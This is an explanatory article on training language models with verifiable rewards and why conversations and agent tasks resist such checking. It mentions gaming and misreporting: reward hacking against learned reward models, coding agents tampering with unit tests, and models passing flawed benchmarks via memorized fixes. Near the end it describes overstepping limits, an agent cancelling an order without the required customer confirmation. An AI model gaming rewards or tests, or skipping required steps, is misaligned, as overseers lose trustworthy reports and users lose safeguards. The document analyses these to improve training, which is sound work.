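# Extending training on checkable rewards to conversation and agent tasks

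## What is training on checkable rewards, and why does it suit mathematics and code?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, the program grades the attempts, and training then makes attempts like the correct ones more likely. This method accounts for much of the progress of language models in mathematics and programming since late 2024.

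A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, determine how probable each possible next token is. This makes the model a *policy*, a rule for choosing replies or actions. A *rollout* is one complete attempt by the policy. The rollout for a maths problem is the working plus the final answer, while the rollout for an agent that books flights might be forty messages and tool calls. The *reward* is the number assigned to a rollout, and a *verifier* is any procedure that accepts, rejects or scores rollouts during training.

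In RLVR the verifier can be very simple. In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of his textbook on training with human feedback, Nathan Lambert gives the example of adding the prime numbers below 20. The model writes out its working and puts its final answer in a box. A line of code extracts the boxed answer, compares it with 77, and returns a reward of 1 if they match. For a programming task, such as writing a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, the verifier runs the model's code on a few inputs with known outputs and returns 1 if every output is right.

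### From prompt to update

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes the training of R1-Zero, the first of its two main models. Each training step used 32 questions and 16 attempts at each, for a total of 512 attempts, or rollouts. The attempts at one question differ because the model picks each token by a weighted random draw. A rule compared the final answer to a maths question with the known one, while a compiler and a set of prepared test cases checked the code written for programming questions. Rollouts that kept the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags received a further reward.

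To turn those rewards into changes to the parameters, the algorithm gives every rollout an *advantage*, a number that is positive if the rollout did better than the other attempts at the same question and negative if it did worse. The update raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in rollouts with a negative one. Every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so when a correct solution includes a mistake and its correction, the update reinforces both. DeepSeek also limited how much one update could change the model and penalized drift from a reference copy, which it replaced every 400 steps. It trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step.

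### The group-relative advantage

DeepSeek's rule for computing the advantage is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which its researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The usual algorithm before that, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. That network is typically about as large as the policy, which makes it expensive. GRPO does without it and uses the average reward of the group as the expectation:

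advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Take eight attempts at one problem, two of them right (reward 1) and six wrong (reward 0). The mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The squared distance from the mean is 0.5625 for a right attempt and 0.0625 for a wrong one; averaged over the eight attempts that makes 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. So a right attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and a wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The two large positive numbers and the six small negative ones add up to zero. (The exact values depend on the convention for the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. Dividing by seven instead of eight gives about +1.62 and −0.54.)

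Training reinforces a correct attempt more strongly when correct attempts are rarer. If only one attempt in eight had been right, its advantage would have been about +2.65, compared with +1 for each correct attempt if four had been right.

If all eight attempts are wrong, every reward is 0 and so is the mean, which makes every numerator 0. The same happens if all eight are right, because every reward and the mean are then 1. The standard deviation is also 0 in both cases, so programmers add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. Every advantage is then 0, and the rewards from that problem contribute nothing to the update.

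Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that with right-or-wrong rewards, and ignoring the limit on step size and the drift penalty, the update from one group moves the model towards the correct attempts and away from the incorrect ones, scaled by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For k correct attempts out of G, this standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, which is largest when half the attempts are correct and zero when all or none are. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that all G attempts get the same result is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, that is under 1% when p is one half, but about two thirds when p is 5%. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick found that 44% of groups of eight would produce no signal.

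One remedy is to throw such groups away. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and others, keeps drawing problems until it has filled the batch with ones that have at least one right and one wrong attempt. When the researchers added this filter, the last in a series of changes, the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for high-school students, went from 42 to 50.

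Some people leave out the division by the standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert's textbook, points out that the division gives extra weight to problems that the model gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong. Under Bay and Yearick's formula, other things equal, a problem with one success in eight attempts counts about 66% as much as an evenly split one with the division, and about 44% as much without it.

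A reward has to separate attempts at the same task. GRPO learns nothing from a task if the verifier gives every attempt the same mark, even when that mark is deserved. The same happens when a model is too weak ever to succeed, because every attempt fails. This may partly explain why the method arrived when it did. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning for reasoning seems to have become workable only with the leading models from about 2024 onwards.

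### Learned rewards, and a short history

The GRPO formula does not require rewards to come from a program. *DeepSeekMath* used rewards from a learned model, as does the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of replies, and a separate network called the reward model learns to predict which reply they prefer. Its score serves as the reward. Lambert's example of a task with no answer key is a request to explain opportunity cost, where scoring the reply means judging whether it is clear, accurate, complete and helpful.

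Reward models are attractive because they can score any text. But a reward model's score is only an estimate of what people would think, and training pushes the policy towards replies that score well, including replies that it scores too highly. The judgments used to train a reward model can also come from another model instead of people. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model for R1 on 66,000 pairs of replies judged by DeepSeek-V3, another of its models.

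*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an open family of language models, introduced the name RLVR. The team kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a checking function that gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They trained the model with PPO on about 30,000 prompts, half of them maths problems and half instructions with constraints that a program can test. Lambert, who worked on the project, recalls that they originally planned to call the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards". That name fitted maths but not code, where many different programs can be correct and only testing a program can show whether it is.

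*Tulu 3* found that adding a reward model's score to a program's check of the answer gave worse and noisier results on school maths problems than using the check alone. Even with the programmatic check, models that drifted further from their starting point during training usually had lower average scores across the wider set of tests.

According to Lambert, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models to use this kind of training successfully. R1-Zero is the cleaner demonstration because DeepSeek skipped the usual first stage, in which a model imitates worked examples, and rewarded only correct answers and tidy format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. R1, the model meant for general use, needed more than these rewards, so DeepSeek added reward models for general requests. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700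 steps, because longer use risked corrupting the result (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version published in *Nature*). The rest of the industry has since followed, with more than two dozen technical reports on reasoning models in 2025 alone, and Lambert now calls reinforcement learning a "load-bearing component" of training the most advanced models.

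### Why mathematics and code

The best-known explanation for where the method works comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a while to solve and a moment to check. For other tasks the relation runs the other way: it can take longer to check every claim in an essay than to write the essay, and anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how checkable the task is. He lists five conditions:

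- people agree on what a good solution is;
- checking one solution takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at once;
- the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely;
- the check can rank solutions by how good they are, and does not merely pass or fail them.

Maths and code easily meet the first three conditions, largely because someone has prepared the means of checking in advance. Wei notes that a contest problem is trivial to mark with an answer key, and a programming exercise is quick to mark with a thorough set of tests. Builders of training sets make checking easier still. *DAPO*, for example, used a language model to rewrite maths problems so that each answer was a whole number. Where the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c, which a program can read without error. The fifth condition matters less than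 it seems, since averaging pass-or-fail marks over many examples gives a graded score. The fourth is harder to meet, because even programmatic verifiers reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones, as Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*.

Wei's argument is too weak to justify the word "law". His main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI systems have solved most of them. But he also says that hard-to-check benchmarks struggle to become popular, so his sample contains few tasks on which the law could have failed. He argues more persuasively that a fast, accurate check lets a trainer make a great many updates, each of which carries a lot of information. His five conditions are still a useful list of what a conversation or a long agent task would have to supply.

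### Proxies and what they miss

Most of the difficulty lies in the fourth condition. Any reward is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want from the model. Checking whether the proxy still works after training requires a *gold measure*, a more trusted but more expensive measure of quality that is not used in training, such as the judgment of careful human experts. *Reward hacking* is raising the reward by exploiting a gap between the proxy and what it stands for. The typical sign is that the proxy keeps rising while the gold measure stalls or falls.

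A chart in *DeepSeek-R1* shows the score from DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model rising over training while the trained model's results on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, get worse. DeepSeek interprets this as reward hacking, and the pattern fits. But Codeforces measures programming, not helpfulness, so the chart alone can't rule out that the model became more helpful while losing some programming skill. Human ratings of the same replies would have been a better measure of helpfulness. Guo and colleagues say that reliable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing, and that rewards assigned by a model become easier to exploit as training goes on.

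*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), from the group that builds Alibaba's Qwen models, proposes three requirements for a training reward, which can be used to compare proxies. *Scalability* means the reward is easy enough to produce in bulk. *Faithfulness* means it reflects what the user intended rather than a narrow substitute. *Robustness* means it stays faithful on unusual or adversarial inputs, and under optimization by a policy that keeps improving.

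The team argues that most existing methods meet only two of these. Unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers write for their code, are scalable and fairly robust but check only a small part of what the user wanted. Language models acting as judges are scalable and can capture much more of the user's intent, but a policy learns to exploit them as it gets stronger. Expert review is faithful and robust but far too slow and expensive for a training run like R1-Zero's, which produced more than five million rollouts.

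This is a rough classification, not a measurement. "Fairly robust" somewhat overrates unit tests, which can be flawed, and the Qwen Team itself catches coding agents tampering with them. Still, the scheme shows why contest mathematics was a good place to start. Comparing two whole numbers takes almost no computation, a wrong number is hard to get accepted, and the number is most of what the problem asked for. Code is less suitable, because a program can pass every test and still be slow, unreadable, or wrong on an input nobody thought to try.

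## Why can a conversation not be marked right or wrong?

Unlike a contest problem, a request for advice usually doesn't contain everything needed to answer it, and the answer isn't a single number. Suppose Ruth, a hospital pharmacist on £46,000 a year, has an offer of £52,000 from a company further from home, and asks a chatbot whether to accept. The conversation lasts ten turns, each consisting of one message from her and one reply. At turn 2 she writes that money matters most. At turn 3 she gives the cost of the longer commute. At turn 5 she pastes in the contract, which obliges her to repay a £3,000 signing bonus if she leaves within two years. At turn 6 the chatbot asks what her weeks are like now, and over the next two turns she reveals that her father is ill and that she mainly wants to get away from her manager. At turn 10 she asks for an email to the company, under 120 words, requesting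 a later start date.

Several separate obstacles stand in the way of scoring this conversation, and they call for different remedies.

### A goal that the model cannot see

A verifier compares an attempt with a target. Here the target is what Ruth wants, which is only partly in the text. A reply at turn 2 that recommends the better-paid job fits her stated goal but not her actual one. Marking that reply against what she revealed at turn 8 would penalize the model for not knowing something it hadn't been told, but marking it against turn 2 alone would reward a model that never asks her what else matters.

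MIT Sloan describes the same gap in financial advice from language models. A typical user asks where to invest $50 now and $25 a month after that. The advice improved when the prompt also included details that ordinary users leave out, such as living costs, retirement age and the risk of losing a job.

A user's goal can also change, partly because of the conversation. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model once a day for five days. Participants' views of the AI's competence and usefulness, and their sense of closeness to it, changed mostly through repeated exposure, and much less through whether the model had personal information about them. Asking the AI for advice also affected how willing they said they were to ask other people. The study had no comparison group without conversations, so the evidence for the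 effect of exposure is change over time. Attitudes to advice also differ from life goals. Still, the finding makes one kind of reward hacking easy to imagine. If the reward is Ruth's satisfaction at turn 10, a policy can raise it by talking her into a goal that is easy to satisfy.

### Many good replies

There is no single right email for turn 10. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) point out in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* that open-ended requests have many different good replies, so a checking program has no unambiguous answer to compare a reply with. This affects much of what people use chatbots for. The paper cites OpenAI's figures, in which writing makes up roughly a quarter of ChatGPT use and about 40% of work-related messages.

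A task can still be checked when its correct answers vary. Correct programs vary too, and we test them by running them. The nearest equivalent for Ruth's email would be to send it and see what happens.

Variety among good replies also causes a problem in the training algorithm. If eight drafts are equally good, they should receive equal rewards and produce no update. But a judge that scores drafts out of ten will probably give them slightly different scores, and GRPO enlarges those differences when it divides by the standard deviation. Four drafts at 7.0 and four at 7.1 produce advantages of −1 and +1, exactly as four drafts at 2 and four at 9 would. Unless the trainer drops that division, the judge's trivial preferences affect the policy as much as its important ones.

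### Results that arrive late or never

Whether Ruth was right to move depends on how the next year goes. A trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gives some idea of what it takes to find out. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 UK residents to a 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. About 95% came back two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% reported following the model's advice, compared with 59.5% in the control group, but their well-being was no better than the control group's. People whose chatbot had their personal details did report higher well-being than those whose chatbot lacked them, which fits the idea that missing context makes advice worse.

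This would be far too slow as a source of rewards. The whole trial would have supplied enough rollouts for four and a half of R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps. It would also be expensive. Akbulut and colleagues paid participants $20 an hour for sessions that averaged 26 minutes, or about $8.70 per conversation. At that rate, R1-Zero's five million rollouts would have cost around $46 million in participants' pay, and the resulting data would have been survey answers rather than records of how people's lives turned out.

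The signal would also be very weak. If roughly two thousand people who got advice ended up, on average, no happier than people who had chatted about hobbies, one person's mood three weeks later is almost no evidence of the quality of one conversation. And nobody can observe how Ruth would have fared in the job she turned down.

### Advice that the person cannot judge

Asking Ruth for a rating at the end is much quicker. She can tell whether the replies were clear and considerate, but probably not whether the model interpreted the repayment clause correctly, since that is part of what she wanted help with.

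Acting on advice also doesn't show that people have checked it. Luettgau and colleagues found no detectable difference in how often people followed low-stakes and high-stakes advice. People who rated their problem as very severe were the least likely to follow the advice, but 62% of them still did. People do use some judgment. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which participants seldom adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification. But raters can spot a bad justification by reading it, whereas they can't tell from the text that a well-justified claim is false, so their ratings reward what they can see, including flattery.

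Experts can see more. To protect participants, Luettgau and colleagues recruited licensed clinicians, career coaches and counsellors to write grading criteria and mark sample replies, then trained a small language model on the marks. In a test that left out the middle grade of a five-point scale, the model told safe replies from harmful ones with 96% accuracy. On the full scale, its accuracy was 70%. Such a filter can block dangerous advice, but it isn't much help in choosing between two safe answers to Ruth.

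### One score for ten turns

Even a perfectly trustworthy score at the end of the conversation would leave the problem of *credit assignment*, which means working out which actions earned the reward. *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark and training method for emotional conversations, points out that one final reward can't show which turn helped and which did harm. If the model misread the contract at turn 5, asked its excellent question at turn 6 and ended with a high score, GRPO reinforces both turns. The score may also owe more to Ruth than to the model, because half of this conversation came from her, whereas a maths solution is all the policy's own work.

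Comparing several replies to the same message at each turn would be more precise. *MICA* (2026), a paper on emotional support, explains that this is impractical because each reply starts a different branch of the conversation, so the number of conversations grows exponentially. Eight alternatives at each of ten turns would produce 8^10 conversations, more than a billion.

Researchers can't run even two branches of a conversation with a real person. In remarks that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his weblog, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that a training environment must be resettable, efficient and rewardable. Ruth is not resettable, because she can't return to turn 6 and hear a different question as if for the first time. This is one reason researchers use language models to play the user.

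Cheaper methods divide up the credit by rule. *UserRL* (2025), a framework for training agents that interact with users, tests two of them among others. One treats all turns equally. The other, reward-to-go, credits each turn with the rewards from that point onward, shrinking the more distant ones:

credit for turn t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …

Here r_t is the reward at turn t and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. If the only reward is 1 at turn 10 and γ is 0.9, the email at turn 10 gets a credit of 1, the question at turn 6 gets 0.9^4, or about 0.66, and the misread contract at turn 5 gets 0.59. The misreading earns credit because the rule considers only how far each turn is from the reward, regardless of whether the turn helped. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey, warns of the same problem in search agents, where a final reward can give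 too much credit to the last step or too little to the decisive earlier ones.

One approach is to score individual turns. *EIBench* simulates a user whose emotional state changes after each reply, and uses those changes as rewards. *MICA* combines the reward for a turn with the total reward from that turn onward. Both assign credit more sensibly, but they need a trustworthy score for each turn, and what Ruth wanted at turn 2 is still just as hidden.

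### No fact, a costly fact, an unobserved fact

In all these situations the trainer lacks a mark, but for three different reasons.

Sometimes there is no single correct answer. Ruth may have to weigh a job she would enjoy against living close to her father, and if both choices are reasonable, no amount of checking will show that one is correct. The same is true of two equally polite drafts of the email. A trainer can reward the model for setting out the trade-off accurately and leaving the decision to Ruth, but rewarding one recommendation would push everyone towards the same choice.

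Other questions have an answer that is **costly to find**. An employment lawyer could probably work out within an hour whether the company can enforce the repayment clause. The remedy is to buy some expert judgments and apply them to more cases, for example by writing them into a rubric or training a classifier on them, as Luettgau and colleagues did.

Finally, a fact may exist but go **unobserved**. Ruth had some goal in mind at turn 2, and a year from now she will either be glad of her choice or not. More expertise won't help, because the lawyer can't see these things either, so someone has to ask her. The model can easily ask about her goal during the conversation, but finding out whether she is glad of her choice means contacting her again. The best available evidence of how a different choice would have turned out is an average from a randomised trial.

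Real advice mixes these cases. NYU's *AI advice in the real world*, a research page on questions about fraud, stalking and other threats, requires a good answer to come from the right sources, fit the user's situation, and lead to safe and feasible actions. A specialist can check the sources. But the user may not have mentioned her situation, and whether the actions were safe may become clear only after she takes them.

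### What a program can check

Some parts of Ruth's conversation would still suit an ordinary verifier.

| Part of the conversation | A program can check | A program cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Commuting costs | £14 a day × 3 days × 46 weeks = £1,932, which leaves £4,068 of the £6,000 rise | Whether this is the right sum (the rise is before tax, but she pays fares out of taxed income) |
| The contract | The words in quotation marks appear in the text she pasted | Whether this clause matters most, and whether the explanation of it is correct |
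| The email | It has fewer than 120 words and mentions a start date | Whether it is tactful and likely to work |
| The model's questions | The reply contains a question | Whether the question was worth asking |
| The recommendation | The reply contains one | Whether Ruth should follow it |

The checks in the middle column are useful because they can catch serious errors, such as a misquoted contract. But a bad reply can pass all of them, and training on such checks has had side effects.

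Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained models on instructions that short Python functions can test, such as limits on length, required keywords and rules for formatting or copying text. They wrote 29 new kinds of constraint for training and another 58 for a test, IFBench, so that a model could not succeed just by memorising familiar constraints. Training an 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 improved its ability to follow constraints it had not practised, raising its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. Its score on IFEval, an older test, rose from 81.1 to 92.2.

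On AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges replies to general requests, the score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues call this slight harm, but a loss of more than a third seems more than slight. Scores on school maths and general knowledge fell by only one to two points. Pyatkin and colleagues also noticed that the trained models tended to put the constraint ahead of the task. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word, many ordinary models will break the rule to give a better recipe, while the trained models tend to follow the rule and give a worse one. This behaviour is consistent with the drop on AlpacaEval 2, though the size of the loss in quality is uncertain because the judge's score is only a proxy for it. Pyatkin and colleagues suggest adding a reward model's score to balance the constraint checks. *VerIF* (2025) takes a related approach, checking hard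 constraints with code and soft ones with a reasoning model.

### Rewarding a model for holding back

A program can also check a conversation if the trainer builds it from a problem with a known answer. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used such conversations in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* to address a weakness that Laban and colleagues had documented. Models do much worse when they receive a task in pieces than when they receive it all at once. They tend to answer too early and then build on their own guesses.

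In one example, the question is how many vines Steve needs for his cherry tomatoes. Later messages add that he eats six tomatoes a day, twice as many as his girlfriend, and that a vine yields three a week. Together the couple eat 63 a week, so the answer is 21 vines. An untrained model assumed in the first turn that Steve wanted ten plants, and its final answer was ten vines.

Li and colleagues took 1,000 maths problems and 1,000 programming problems and cut them into as many as five pieces. In most training conversations the model received every piece. In about one in ten, they withheld some, so that the problem had no answer. The reward depends only on the model's last reply:

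- if the problem is solvable, 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise;
- if it is unsolvable, 1 for abstaining and 0 otherwise.

The usual answer key or set of tests checks correctness, and a text search for the word "Abstain" checks abstention. Training starts with whole problems, then moves to problems split into two pieces, then three, and so on. The number of pieces goes up each time the model's average reward reaches 80% of its early level on whole problems. Without this curriculum, a model early in training would fail almost every five-piece conversation and learn very little.

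The main measure is accuracy with the pieces spread over several turns, divided by accuracy with the same pieces in one message. For Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the average ratio over four kinds of task rose from 62.6% to 75.1%. The model abstained on 73.4% of unsolvable problems, up from 33.5%, according to GPT-4o, whose verdicts on abstention agreed with human labels in at least 92 of 100 cases. Teaching the same model to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro left the average ratio almost unchanged, at 62.7%. In maths, the trained model was nearly as accurate over several turns (82.2%) as in one (87.2%). It also improved on database tasks, which were not in its training data. On "actions", another kind of task missing from that data, its accuracy was only 52.3% over several turns, compared with 97.4% in one.

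The two rewards are hard to balance. When Li and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, without any unsolvable problems, it abstained on 17.4% of the unsolvable problems in the test, down from 23.0% before training. With unsolvable problems in half the training conversations, it abstained on 92.8%, but its main score fell from 58.8% to 27.4%. Abstaining is much easier to learn than solving problems, so the model overused it.

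Ruth's conversation lacks nearly everything that made checking possible in this set-up. Li and colleagues fixed the pieces in advance, so the "user" never reacts to a reply, changes her mind or volunteers something because of a good question. They know which problems are solvable because they removed the missing pieces themselves, but nobody can say at which turn the model has heard enough from Ruth. The reward also gives the same mark to a bare "Abstain" as to a reply that identifies exactly what is missing, though Ruth needs the model to ask for what is missing. Li and colleagues acknowledge that maths and code may not capture the complexity of open-domain dialogue. The method does teach a model to hold back until it has the facts, which a good adviser also needs to do.

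### What researchers have tried since 2024

In August 2024, shortly before OpenAI released o1, Karpathy argued that nobody had yet convincingly demonstrated real reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain at scale. He called the reward model in RLHF "just a vibe check" that a policy soon learns to game (also reproduced in Willison, 2024). He asked how anyone could give an objective reward for summarising an article, telling a joke, answering a slightly ambiguous question about installing software, or rewriting Java code in Python. The Java example now seems to be the exception, because a trainer can run the same tests on both programs.

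Researchers have since worked on the rest of the list in several ways. Zhang and colleagues describe two methods from 2025, VeriFree and RLPR, that need no checking program and instead reward the model according to the probability it assigns to a known reference answer. These methods extend training to more subjects, but they still require a reference answer, which Ruth's question lacks. Others have a model score each reply against a rubric or checklist, and Zhang and colleagues themselves turn pairs of replies into multiple-choice questions. Other work, including *EIBench* and *UserRL*, builds practice environments for whole interactions.

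Karpathy's view has shifted only in part. By December 2025 he was describing RLVR as a major new stage of training, with maths and code puzzles as his examples. In April 2026, in a post that Willison quoted, he still contrasted unit tests with writing, which he called "much harder to explicitly judge". He also said that programming has progressed faster partly because it is worth more to business customers, so the biggest share of a laboratory's staff works on it. If he is right, conversation lags partly because fewer people have been working on it.

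## Why can agent tasks be checked only in part?

Ruth's conversation produced only text, but an agent's work usually changes something that a program can inspect. For example, a booking agent adds a row to a database, and a coding agent edits files. An *end-state check* tests the final condition of the database, file or program, not how the agent reached it. These checks are best developed in programming, because programmers were writing tests for their code long before anyone used those tests to train a model.

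### How an old code change becomes a task

Programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, report a fault by opening an *issue*. Someone then proposes a change, called a *pull request*, which often contains both a fix and some new tests. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team explains how it turns these records into training tasks in bulk. Its software

1. splits the change into the fix and the tests;
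2. restores the code to its state before the fix;
3. adds the tests and runs them, and they must fail;
4. adds the fix and runs the tests again, and they must pass.

If either run gives the wrong result, an agent tries to repair the test script. During training, the policy gets the old code and a description of the problem, writes its own fix, and earns the reward if the tests pass.

SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, uses the same idea. One of its problems involves a function in SymPy, a Python library for mathematics, that looks for whole numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, the function misses x = 0 when p divides a. For example, with n = 5, a = 17 × 17 and p = 17, zero is a correct answer, but the old code doesn't return it. A test that checks for 0 with those numbers therefore fails on the old code and passes on the repaired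 code. SWE-bench also runs regression tests, which pass both before and after the fix, to catch changes that break something else. Both sets of tests are hidden from the model.

The fail-then-pass rule tries the verifier on only two programs, the old, incorrect code and the original programmer's correct fix. It doesn't show how the tests treat the many other fixes a policy might write. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) sets a much stricter standard, under which a task is valid only if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. A verifier can fall short of this by failing a good rollout (*false rejection*) or passing a bad one (*false acceptance*).

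### Good fixes that fail

The SymPy task produces false rejections. The original pull request fixed three issues, and its tests cover all three, but the task description mentions only the one about zero. Models often fixed that issue but failed the tests for the other two.

The example comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems that OpenAI selected in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, each reviewed by three software engineers. For the new audit, OpenAI took the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers examine each. The engineers found serious faults in the tests or description of at least 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of one particular solution. In 18.8%, they checked for features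 not mentioned in the description, as in the SymPy task. Another 5.1% had other faults.

Tests can fail a correct fix over a detail as small as a function's name. In one problem from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description doesn't mention that name. If a correct fix names the function anything else, the tests crash before checking the fix's behaviour.

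The 59.4% is the error rate among the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model kept failing them, so the rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500, and nobody audited the other 362.

A bad test can do more harm in training than in a benchmark. Suppose eight attempts at the Pylint problem are all correct, but only one happens to use the name the test requires. Under GRPO, that attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38, so the update teaches the model to guess a name. If none of the eight guesses it, all eight get an advantage of zero and the computation is wasted.

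A model may also have memorized the name already. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter in the web framework Django that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning referred to the Django version that introduced the parameter. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the description for at least some problems. An overly strict test thus rewards a model for having memorized the published fix.

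OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Software agents under human supervision confirmed that 200 of these were broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a separate review by five engineers per task found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so their counts leave out any broken tasks the filter missed.

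The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, passing every sound task would give a score of only 70%, so the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It could have done so because some tests were too weak, because it guessed what a strict test required, or because it had access to the published fix.

Dan and colleagues, from Scale AI and Reflection AI, then tried to repair the benchmark. They changed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%). This figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because for 223 of those tasks they changed only the grading files. The faults that matter most here are requirements that the tests enforced but the instruction left out (141 tasks) or contradicted (15 tasks). One sentence was usually enough to repair the instruction. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task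 nor the reference fix, then had to solve the task from the new text alone.

This kind of repair is slow. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours per task. Repairing a training set of 10,000 tasks with the same proportion flagged would take about 5,500 hours.

The Qwen Team uses a cheaper method for its training data. A model explores the code, reads the tests, and decides whether the instruction is clear and whether the tests match it. Some instructions are only a few words long, and others depend on a private chat that the policy can't read. Some tests pass only if the code repeats a spelling mistake from the original fix. The most accurate version of this judge was compared with human labels using F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. It scored 91 out of 100 on whether the instruction is clear and 81 on whether the tests match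 it. The Qwen Team also found that bad tasks were much more common among those its model never solved, so a task that looks hard may be broken. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench, and left results on SWE-bench Verified about the same.

Reading a test is a limited way to judge it, so *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) also loosens a suspect test and runs it on failed fixes that may be correct. The unrepaired code must still fail the looser test, and the reference fix and the fixes that passed before must still pass it. Loosening any test lets more fixes through, so the informative comparison is between suspect tests and tests nobody suspected.

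A simpler remedy is to derive the instruction and the tests from the same document. For example, *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) asks an agent to upgrade an interpreter for the Lua programming language to version 5.4, then runs Lua's official tests for that version. This avoids most arguments about unstated details, but it only works for tasks that have a published specification, and most requests to agents don't have one.

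### Bad fixes that pass

False acceptance is harder to notice than false rejection. When a test rejects a good fix, someone may investigate the failure, but a bad fix that passes looks like any other success. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, engineers and agents also differed most on weak tests, which engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and agents in 4.1%.

*What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified in which 7.8% of the fixes that passed were wrong. Dan and colleagues give an extreme example from SWE-bench Pro. The task was to add a cache, which stores results so that a program can reuse them. The tests covered only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stored or returned anything would pass.

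A fix can pass the developers' tests and still be wrong, and OpenAI's audits show that some correct fixes fail them. *SWE-ABS* (2026), a project to strengthen such tests, is therefore only partly right to call them "necessary but insufficient conditions" for a correct fix. Its method is still useful. It generates plausible but wrong fixes that pass the existing tests, then writes new tests to catch them.

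Tests can also miss side effects, where a fix solves the reported problem but causes trouble elsewhere. Regression tests catch some of these, but only where someone has already written one. *SWE-Gate* (2026), a benchmark of 303 tasks from 75 code repositories, adds tests for the additional requirements that maintainers raise when they review a change. In one task, the fix has to leave certain fields out of a program's output. An ordinary test checks that the fields are gone, and an added test checks that older software can still read the output.

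Adding tests can't catch every flaw, because some qualities don't suit a test. A web page can load without errors and still look bad, so the Qwen Team has a model judge web pages instead.

### The route taken

Even a perfect test of the result doesn't check how the agent reached it. For example, an agent may be required to ask customers to confirm before it cancels an order. If it cancels the right order without asking, the database will still be correct and the agent will pass the test.

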